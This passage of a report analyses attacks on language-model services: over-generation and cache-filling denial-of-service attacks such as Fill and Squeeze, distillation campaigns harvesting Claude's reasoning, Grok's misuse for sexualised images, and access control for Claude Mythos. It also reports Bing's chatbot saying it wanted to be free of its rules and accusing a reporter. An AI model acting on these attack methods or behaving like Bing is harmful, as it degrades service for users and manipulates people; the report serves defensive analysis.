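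### Keeping requests out of step

One remedy is rate-limited admission, in which the server admits no more requests per step than it could finish in the staggered state, even if more would fit in memory. In the example the limit is 10, so an unusually large group can never form. The limit has no effect when demand is low.

The researchers tested this only in a simulation of one Nvidia A100 GPU, with 512-token prompts and answers of 100 to 250 tokens. Without the limit, the simulated server evicted requests 2,232 times. With a limit of five new requests per step, it evicted none, throughput rose by 28% and average latency fell by 19%. They found the best limit by trying every whole number from one to ten, and an operator would have to adjust it as traffic changes.

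The other remedy is to mix requests with different answer lengths on the same GPU. Suppose half the answers are 100 tokens long and half are 200. If the server admits too many requests in one step, they finish 100 and 200 steps later, and their replacements finish after 200, 300 and 400 steps. These times are all multiples of 100, so the groups keep coinciding. If the answers are 100 and 101 tokens long, the requests finish after 100 and 101 steps and their replacements after 200, 201 and 202, so the large group gradually spreads out.

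The researchers proved that if two answer lengths have no common divisor greater than 1, the server settles into the staggered state from any starting point, provided that the prompts are long enough. The required prompt length grows with the cube of the longer answer's length. By their approximate formula, an equal mix of 20-token and 21-token answers needs prompts of about 1,700 tokens, while an equal mix of 101-token and 200-token answers needs prompts of nearly 700,000 tokens, which hardly anyone sends. The researchers suggest that a service with length limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens could change them to 127, 255 and 509, but they acknowledge that this alone does not guarantee stability.

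Mixing answers of different lengths on the same GPUs can still help when the prompts are too short for the proof to apply. In a simulation with 512-token prompts, mixing 20-token and 21-token answers instead of separating them cut evictions by 94% and raised throughput by 18%. On two real GPUs, with answers of 5 to 12 tokens, it cut average evictions from 397 to 9 and raised throughput by 30%.

Evictions can't explain all of that last gain. Even without mixing, the GPUs evicted fewer than 2% of requests, and with such short answers the formula allows a loss of only about 2%. Mixing may also have spread the prefill work more evenly.

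Most chat traffic already mixes answers of different lengths. Lockstep is more likely when one application requests thousands of answers in the same format, such as yes or no, but those answers are short, so the loss is small. The worst case requires long answers of equal length. Honest users rarely produce that pattern, but an attacker would produce it by making every answer run to the service's maximum length.

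### Attacks that make a model write too much

The earliest attacks of this kind on neural networks used sponge examples, which researchers first described in 2020. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as inputs that greatly increase the energy and time a network needs. Later attacks were designed for language models. Some make the model less likely to end its answer, and others make it reason far longer than the question requires.

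These attacks can work well on small models. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, made the model Phi-3 write until it reached the test's token limit in 46% of trials. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, made a small reasoning model write an average of 13,300 tokens on school mathematics problems that normally took it about 420.

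Larger commercial models were more resistant but still vulnerable. On the same type of problem, Miao and colleagues' attack roughly doubled the length of OpenAI o3's output and made DeepSeek-R1's a quarter longer. Another version of the attack made the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro write twelve times as much as usual on these problems and about three times as much on harder tasks.

A long answer uses the operator's GPU time, but it need not delay other users much. Wang, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), using an Nvidia L40S GPU running vLLM with room for 16 requests in a batch. When 50–75% of the requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only 3–5.7%.

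Continuous batching protects the other users. A server that processes fixed batches has to wait for the longest answer in each batch, so one endless answer delays everyone. With continuous batching, that answer takes up only one of the 16 places, and new requests can enter the other 15 as earlier ones finish. Wang and colleagues calculate that a hostile request adds an average delay of at most its prefill time divided by the number of places. If prefill takes 100 milliseconds, that is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer gets.

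Once other users' answers had started, they also came about 7% more slowly. At each step the GPU has to read the caches of all running requests, and the hostile requests had large caches.

This protection works only while the server has free places and memory. Li and colleagues sent ten hostile prompts a minute to a server they had set up, and each prompt took about four minutes to process. By Little's law, about 40 were running at any time, more than twice as many as fit in the batch Wang and colleagues used. After about 80 prompts the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. Li and colleagues report that such attacks can cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

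That figure probably overstates the danger to a modern commercial service. In their results, Li and colleagues describe four RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards running Transformers, a general-purpose library, instead of a dedicated serving program, but in their introduction they attribute the collapse to a server with 16 Ascend chips. A server with more memory would take longer to fill, although continuous batching alone could not prevent it from filling.

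The other tests also suggest that an attack's effect depends on how much memory the server has free. On an emulated service, Miao and colleagues' attack filled only 17% of the cache memory and raised the time to first token from 22 to 40 milliseconds, an increase no user would notice. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, one older attack never forced the server to evict a request and hardly changed the waiting time. Another caused over 3,000 evictions on one model and raised the average wait from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds.

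### Attacking the queue instead of the model

Wang and colleagues therefore designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, to fill the shared memory instead of producing the longest possible answers. It exploits two behaviors of vLLM's scheduler, the part of the program that selects which requests run.

The scheduler admits requests strictly in order of arrival. Once hostile requests have filled most of the memory, the next request in the queue may not fit. The scheduler then stops admitting requests, and everyone behind that one waits, including people whose short questions would have fitted.

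The scheduler also evicts a running request whenever memory overflows. When memory is almost full, a little extra demand is enough to trigger an eviction. Memory soon overflows again, and the server spends much of its time redoing work lost in evictions.

Wang and colleagues measured the average time ordinary users waited for a first token on one GPU. Their basic attack used plain text, and the combined version added an older attack that prolongs reasoning.

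| Model | No attack | Three older attacks | Fill and Squeeze, basic | Fill and Squeeze, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.12–1.80 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 0.13–10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 0.10–13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

In the reported tests, the basic version of the attack made users of the first two models wait 75 to 742 times as long as normal. On the third model, the wait was 68 times as long, and one of the older attacks did more harm. Users whose answers had already begun were affected less, with the time per output token rising by a factor of 2.4 to 5.6.

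Several features of the test favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues used vLLM's default settings, with no limit on how much memory one customer could fill and no filter on prompts. The attacker could use several accounts and had prepared the attack on a system with the same model and type of GPU. The researchers tested only small models and did not attack a commercial service.

More memory weakened the attack. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and with eight the same attack no longer worked. But the operator then has to pay for eight GPUs, and a determined attacker could send more requests. The attack cost about 40% less at busy times because ordinary users had already filled part of the memory.

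The attack also failed against Llama-3.1-8B, where other users waited no longer than usual. The model was limited to 8,192 tokens per request in this test and tended to end its answers early.

SGLang, another serving program, was in some ways easier to block. It reserves memory in advance for the answers it expects, which should reduce overflows but also makes the server reach its limit sooner. With Gemma3-12B, an older attack that did not affect waiting times under vLLM made SGLang users wait an average of 201 seconds.

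### What an attack costs the attacker and everyone else

Wang and colleagues assumed prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, each run of Fill and Squeeze would have cost the attacker $0.42 to $0.95, compared with $0.68 to $1.18 for the older attacks. Preparing an attack can also be cheap. Li and colleagues estimated that finding a prompt that makes a model write at length cost $0.02 to $0.44 for three commercial services in mid-2025, although such prompts seldom worked on unrelated models.

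The price of an attacker's tokens may cover the computing power those requests use, but it doesn't cover the time other users spend waiting or the work the server has to repeat. Suppose 100 more output tokens push a nearly full server over its memory limit, and it evicts a 10,000-token conversation. At the same prices, the attacker pays $0.00015 for those tokens, while processing the 10,000 input tokens again is worth $0.005, or 33 times as much. However, the attacker first has to pay to fill the memory, and the server may still have part of the evicted conversation in storage.

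The imbalance is larger on cheap models. Li and colleagues capped answers at 32,768 tokens in their server test. Ten answers of that length a minute add up to almost 20 million tokens an hour. They list a price of $0.02 per million output tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, the size they attacked, so an hour of such answers would cost about 40 cents. Some providers offered open models for free.

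### Limits on length, requests and spending

Miao and colleagues tested eleven defences on their emulated service, and none brought it fully back to normal. The table shows some of them, with the average number of requests running at once.

| Defence | Requests running | Cache memory in use | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22 ms |
| Attack without defence | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40 ms |
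| Cap on answer length | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30 ms |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% | 31 ms |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 16.3% | 43 ms |
| Spending cap, attacker with one account | 13.2 | 15.0% | 33 ms |
| Spending cap, attacker with several accounts | 15.6 | 15.9% | 54 ms |
| Stopping requests early | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68 ms |

The cap on answer length helped most overall. By Little's law, halving the time a hostile request runs also halves the number running at once. How low the cap has to be depends on the server. The 8,192-token limit protected Llama-3.1-8B on one L40S. On the much weaker server used by Li and colleagues, a cap of 1,024 tokens barely helped, and the server still slowed down at 256 and handled the load only at 128.

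Capping answer length hurts honest users who need long answers. A limit of 128 tokens is less than a third of the average answer length in Nixon and colleagues' data. A reasoning model that reaches its limit may stop before it gives any conclusion, which wastes the user's time and the GPU's computation. An operator could reduce this harm by lowering the cap only when memory runs short, much as beLLMan shortens answers only during congestion.

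The ordinary rate limit had almost no effect, because the attacker sent no more requests than an honest user would. Limits on spending and on addresses worked better against a single identity than against several. For example, blocking IP addresses left 7.4 requests running when the attacker used one address, but 19.3 when the attacker kept switching addresses.

Stopping requests early made matters worse, as more requests were running than with no defence. Miao and colleagues say that new hostile requests quickly took up the freed capacity. That could explain why the defence did not help, but not why it increased the number of running requests. If clients resend requests that the server has stopped, an operator would also need a retry budget to limit the resending.

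Monitoring for excessive reasoning worked nearly as well as the length cap, but it missed up to 65.6% of the answers to hostile requests. It checked each answer only after the model had finished it, typically after 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, and then led to account bans. A hard mathematics problem can produce a similar answer, so a stricter monitor would ban more honest users.

Looking for repeated phrases is simpler but less reliable, since a model can repeat the same ideas in different words. Li and colleagues found that such a detector only slightly delayed their service's collapse. It also reduced throughput from the start, because it had to check every answer, including those to honest users.

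### Sharing memory and GPU time

A memory quota limits how much of the KV cache one customer can fill. Wang and colleagues argue that this prevents any single customer from blocking the queue, but they did not test it. The quota would have to cover all accounts held by the same person or company. With a quota of 10%, one customer could still fill the cache by using ten accounts that seem unrelated.

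A quota strict enough to be useful could exclude honest agents. The prefill GPU that Lu and colleagues used could store 1.09 million tokens, so a 10% quota would allow each customer 109,000. The median Claude Code or Codex call in the *TraceLab* recordings already relied on 119,000 stored tokens. An operator could let customers exceed their quota while memory is free, then evict requests from those over quota first when it runs short. A heavy user's agent would then slow down only at busy times.

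Wang and colleagues discuss evicting the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. The server would then be more likely to evict an attacker's large requests, but also an honest user's request that contains a long document. It would have to repeat more work after each eviction, too.

Another untested proposal is to let small requests pass one that does not fit in memory. This would end most of the blocking, because short questions would no longer wait behind a long document. The long document might then wait indefinitely, as small requests take memory whenever it becomes free, and an attacker could send small requests for this purpose. To prevent this, the scheduler could limit how many requests may pass and then reserve memory for the one at the front. BASIN's priorities protect large sessions in a similar way. Letting requests pass would not stop the evictions, so answers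 already under way could still slow down.

Fair queues divide the GPU's work among users or requests. Li and colleagues tested a version that lets each request generate a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, before moving to the back of the queue. They ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B chips and again sent ten hostile prompts a minute. The fair queue kept the service running against a single attacker.

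Long tasks from legitimate users became slower. At 1,024 tokens per turn, an answer of 10,000 tokens needs ten turns and goes to the back of the queue nine times. Several attackers acting together could still fill the queue and delay everyone. Li and colleagues first say the server pauses a request and saves its state, but in their discussion of the results they say it ends the request and releases its resources, so it is unclear which they tested. If the server ends the request, the fair queue would work much like a cap on answer length.

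The server must still store a paused request's cache. If the cache stays on the GPU, the fair queue shares out computing time but leaves the memory full. If the server moves the cache elsewhere, it has to bring it back before each of the request's turns.

### Charging for the memory a request occupies

Prices per token don't reflect how long a request occupies memory. One request with a 100-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer produces as many output tokens as a hundred requests with prompts and answers of 100 tokens each. At the prices Wang and colleagues assumed, the long request costs about $0.015, while the hundred short ones cost $0.020 because they have more input.

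To compare how much memory they use, add up the tokens that each request holds at every step, as in the formula for capacity:

one long request = 10,000 × (100 + 10,001/2) ≈ 51 million

a hundred short requests = 100 × 100 × (100 + 101/2) ≈ 1.5 million

The long request therefore uses about 34 times as much memory over time for three quarters of the price. A limit on output tokens per minute doesn't account for this difference either, because it counts both as 10,000 tokens.

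An operator could charge for memory by the second, or count it against a customer's allowance. An attacker would then have to pay much more to keep a server full, but a legitimate customer with a hard problem would pay the same rate. If an answer grew from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, the charge for output tokens would double, but the charge for memory would rise about fourfold.

Charging for memory makes most sense when memory is scarce, because a long answer on a half-empty server delays nobody. DeepSeek's higher prices at peak hours partly achieve this, but they depend on the time of day and the number of tokens, not on how full the servers are. Miao and colleagues tested spending caps but not different prices, so their results do not show whether charging for memory would deter an attacker or mainly drive away honest heavy users.

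## Mass probing of models, and limits on accounts and conversations

An exhaustion attack works only if many hostile requests run at the same time, but people who want to provoke a model, copy it or misuse it can spread their requests over weeks and many accounts while the service stays up. In three such episodes, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, Anthropic acted against groups of accounts, and xAI at first restricted its image tool to paying users.

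### Bing's long conversations in February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose of The New York Times talked to it for two hours to test its limits. His account, reprinted in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), describes how he asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. After about an hour, it called itself Sydney and said it loved him. Roose changed the subject to garden rakes and got useful buying advice, but then the declarations of love resumed.

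Other testers got hostile replies. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, the chatbot compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s, according to the agency's report on NBC DFW.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week of testing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

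Both causes fit the way a language model works. It has no record of what kind of assistant it should be beyond its training and the text it is given, which includes the whole conversation so far. After an hour of talk about dark desires, most of that text is about dark desires, so more of the same is a likely continuation. Each strange reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

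On 17 February, in another post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier text that the fault depended on. This was a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. The daily cap did much less against this fault, because a tester could still hold ten sessions a day and each began afresh. It mainly limited how many different provocations one person could try.

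Microsoft expected the caps to bother few people, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But many testers asked for longer chats. Within a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced an increase to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, and promised that ordinary searches would soon stop counting towards the daily total. Huculak (2023), in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, records three more increases in March, to 10 and 120, 15 and 150, and 20 and 200. By June the caps were 30 and 300, according to Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

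From late March, sessions could again run past 15 questions, the point at which Microsoft had seen trouble begin. The cap had given Microsoft time to work on the model, and the company added settings that let users choose a more precise or a more creative tone. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) reported that Bing also began declining to continue many conversations, which restricted the chatbot's capabilities rather than users' access to it.

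Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the same reporters that the release had not been responsible. Critics thought more laboratory testing might have caught the problem. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, replied that a million testers had encountered a handful of bad cases, which a company could find only by letting customers use the product. Microsoft had not expected anyone to chat for hours, which is a reason to start with a small group.

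### Copying a model through its answers

A cap on conversation length does not hinder someone who needs only one answer per conversation, which is usually enough for distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict those answers token by token.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because a full solution to a mathematics problem gives the student each step to imitate, while a final answer alone leaves it to work out the steps. A developer can also have the teacher score several of the student's answers, then train the student further so that it is more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

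AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. It said they had together made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China.

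Anthropic's next full account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
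| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | | No figure |

Most of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of tools. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 35 a second. Anthropic did not say what share of Claude's total traffic this was, but the campaign used capacity in months when the company was rationing subscribers' use.

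Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' and kept them for training. These customers were getting a different company's model, whereas suspicious users usually fear getting a cheaper version of the one they chose. Their data was also going to an American company. The forwarded requests included passwords for a Russian government database and footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu.

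### How Anthropic recognised the campaigns

A single request revealed little about its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. In Moonshot's case, data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training, and could compare the timing of the requests with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other AI companies had seen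 the same actors on their services.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers to recognise extraction and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also shared technical details with other companies and the authorities, and tightened verification for the educational, research and startup programmes that fraudsters used most.

OpenAI had complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that the company first saw in early July. The operators sought its models' protected reasoning, the working that OpenAI withholds from the final answer. They obtained it by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

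### Replies and objections

None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June or September. By then the dispute had reached governments, and China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

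Critics on X accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because of how AI companies train their own models, according to a news report reposted by MEXC. Fortune (2026) covered the related argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The criticism of training is fair, since Anthropic can hardly claim that learning from other people's text is always wrong. But it does not excuse using fake identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers.

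Anthropic has interests of its own here because it competes with the companies it accuses and argues that distillation is a reason to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It has not published the records that would let outsiders check who was behind the accounts.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supported the accusations in a joint advisory in September. They named six companies and called distillation the core of these companies' AI development. Their evidence on DeepSeek contains an obvious error. The models they say it copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not exist until later in 2025. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. Either way, the list cannot show how R1, released in January 2025, acquired its abilities.

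It is also hard to say how much the copying achieved. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The copying therefore probably helped the companies, but this doesn't show how much of their progress came from Claude's answers rather than their own work.

### Why a limit on each account fails

Suppose somebody controls 20,000 accounts and sends 40 requests a day from each:

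20,000 × 40 = 800,000 requests a day

Forty requests a day is ordinary for someone who uses a chatbot at work, and fewer than the 56 calls in an average Copilot session. To cut the total to 8,000 a day with a per-account limit, the operator would have to restrict every account to one request every two and a half days, and nearly all honest customers would leave. A limit of 20 a day would halve the total, but the actor could restore it by opening another 20,000 accounts.

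The number of accounts is realistic, since Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 at once. The real campaigns also look unremarkable when divided up this way. The figures for Alibaba's spring campaign come from a letter to two US senators, reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
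|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded requests over ten days | 5,380 | Fewer than 6 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |

These are averages, and some accounts were probably idle or banned on any given day, so the active ones may have sent more. A single developer running coding agents could send even 860 requests a day, and Anthropic's ordinary rate limits allow thousands a minute.

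If an operator can show that the accounts belong together, it can count all 800,000 requests against one customer or ban the whole group. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, because new accounts soon replace those it bans one at a time. Grouping the right accounts is difficult because a university or large company may also have thousands of people who use the same network and ask similar questions.

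### What identity checks, payment checks and shared warnings add

An identity check ties an account to a person or company. If each of the 20,000 accounts needs a different real identity, the actor has to find 20,000 of them. The check also means a banned customer can't simply return under another name. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it does not serve, and bans accounts whose holders fail to provide it.

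Identity checks reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who has asked a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem may not want their passport linked to the conversation. The operator or a contractor also holds documents that it could leak, as OpenAI leaked some subscribers' payment details in 2023. Some people have no suitable documents, or live in a country whose documents the system doesn't accept. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but anyone flagged by mistake has to pass the check to keep working.

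Payment checks are weaker proof of identity, since fraudsters also use stolen cards, but they make abuse more expensive. At $20 per account per month, 20,000 accounts cost $400,000 a month, although this may not deter someone spending other people's money. Payments also leave traces that link accounts, as they did for DeepSeek. The American agencies advise companies to compare what subscribers pay with how much they use, and to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. Honest heavy users can also show either pattern. Requiring payment by card excludes people who don't have a card or can't afford the service.

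Shared warnings help when an actor moves from one company to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. The second company could have acted sooner if it had known what to look for. The agencies therefore recommend comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers.

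But if one company wrongly identifies a customer as a distiller and warns the others, that customer could lose access to several services at once and might never learn why. Competitors would also be exchanging information about their customers. Both risks are smaller if companies share the technical signs of a campaign and each investigates its own accounts, but this takes longer.

All three measures can miss a fraudster who steals a legitimate customer's API key, because the account has already passed its checks, and blocking it cuts off the victim. They can also miss companies that buy saved conversations from third parties, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, without opening an account. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected users, but most AI companies make their money by selling to the public.

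### Giving away less reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have also reduced what a distiller can learn from each answer. Opening more accounts does not get around this limit, because it applies to all of them. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and later versions prevent new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning.

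In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can measure this only for campaigns it knows about, so the true reduction may be smaller.

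*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests of its own models, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries, which supports withholding the exact reasoning. A distiller may still make up some of the difference, since *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective at first fail once the distiller trains the student further.

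Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If customers see only a summary, the agent may do more damage before anyone stops it.

Blocking also produces errors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the classifiers' false positive rate at under 0.1% but notes that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests it blocks. On a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would wrongly block 100,000 of them.

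The American agencies suggest going further and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. This is the riskiest proposal for honest customers, because someone wrongly suspected may rely on a deliberately worsened answer, whereas someone blocked by mistake at least gets an error and can complain. Companies that adopted the practice could also no longer promise that they never degrade their models on purpose.

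### Grok's image tool and the paying users

Someone distilling a model needs thousands of answers, but a single image can seriously harm the person it shows. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Users could request these edits by replying publicly to someone's photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

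On 9 January, Grok began refusing image requests in public posts on X from users without a paid subscription. Those users could still use the separate Grok app and website. The British prime minister's office objected that the change turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. A spokesman for the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, said it did not want to see such images whether or not the user had paid. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January.

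Their objection holds even if the paywall worked as intended. Suppose 5% of the people misusing Grok had subscriptions and made as many images per person as everyone else. The total for 11 days would fall by 95%, from 3 million to 150,000, but over a thousand of the remaining images would show children. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the most determined users are the most likely to pay. A rate limit that removes 95% of excess traffic may save an overloaded service, but a regulator can't accept the unlawful images that remain after a 95% cut.

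Payment adds a record of who made the request, which can help the police afterwards. X made this argument when it kept the payment requirement, though it was also earning money from the subscriptions. The record doesn't protect the person in the picture at the time of the request.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying subscribers, and that it would block the creation of such images in countries where they were illegal. The main protection thus changed from limiting who could use the tool to limiting what it could do. The new rule depended on Grok recognising forbidden requests and on X applying the rule everywhere people could reach the tool. Journalists who tested Grok over the following weeks still obtained sexualised pictures of people, in some cases after telling it that the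 person had not consented.

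## Claude Mythos: who gets access, and how many

X first restricted who could use Grok's image tool and later restricted what the tool would do. Anthropic took the same two steps with Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits security flaws in software, but it set the limits on access before release and spent two months building the limits on what the model would do.

### A few dozen organisations in April

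Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company would not sell to the public. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

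Anthropic benefits when people think its model is formidable, but outside results support much of the description. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos.

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. It named 11 at launch: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Members could search their own systems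 and open-source code for flaws, and simulate attacks to test their defences.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Split equally among 50 organisations, the full $100 million would give each $2 million, enough for 16 billion output tokens at those prices. Cost would therefore have done little to limit use at first.

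Anthropic relied almost entirely on restricting who could use Claude Mythos, because it did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs.

### Outsiders on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, and the person said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

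Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Tech Brew (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence that the group had affected Anthropic's systems, and noted that the group had Mythos before CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, did.

The incident weakens the argument that access is easy to monitor when few organisations have it. Anthropic counted organisations, but each one has employees, contractors and suppliers, and the weak point here was apparently a supplier. Admitting 20 organisations instead of 50 might not have prevented the incident. The group also used the model for two weeks before the news broke. Anthropic has not said whether it had noticed by then, but its statement mentions a report, not detection by its own monitoring.

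### The dispute over 70 more organisations

In late April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House objected. An administration official, speaking anonymously about private conversations, confirmed this to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

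The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons, the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power. The concern about computing power comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, who said officials feared that more users would make Mythos less useful to the government, where the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names the AI adviser David Sacks as one of the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals, but does not quote him. On the record, an unnamed White House official told the Journal only that the administration was balancing innovation and security.

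Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg. An unnamed spokesperson told Axios, "Compute is not a constraint," and said the company was discussing additional members with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*).

Neither side published how busy the machines running Mythos were, which would settle the matter. If the first 50 organisations used 40% of the machines' capacity, 120 organisations using them equally heavily would need 96%, and by the simple queue formula the average request would take 15 times as long. If the first 50 used only 10%, the total would be 24% and users would barely notice the difference.

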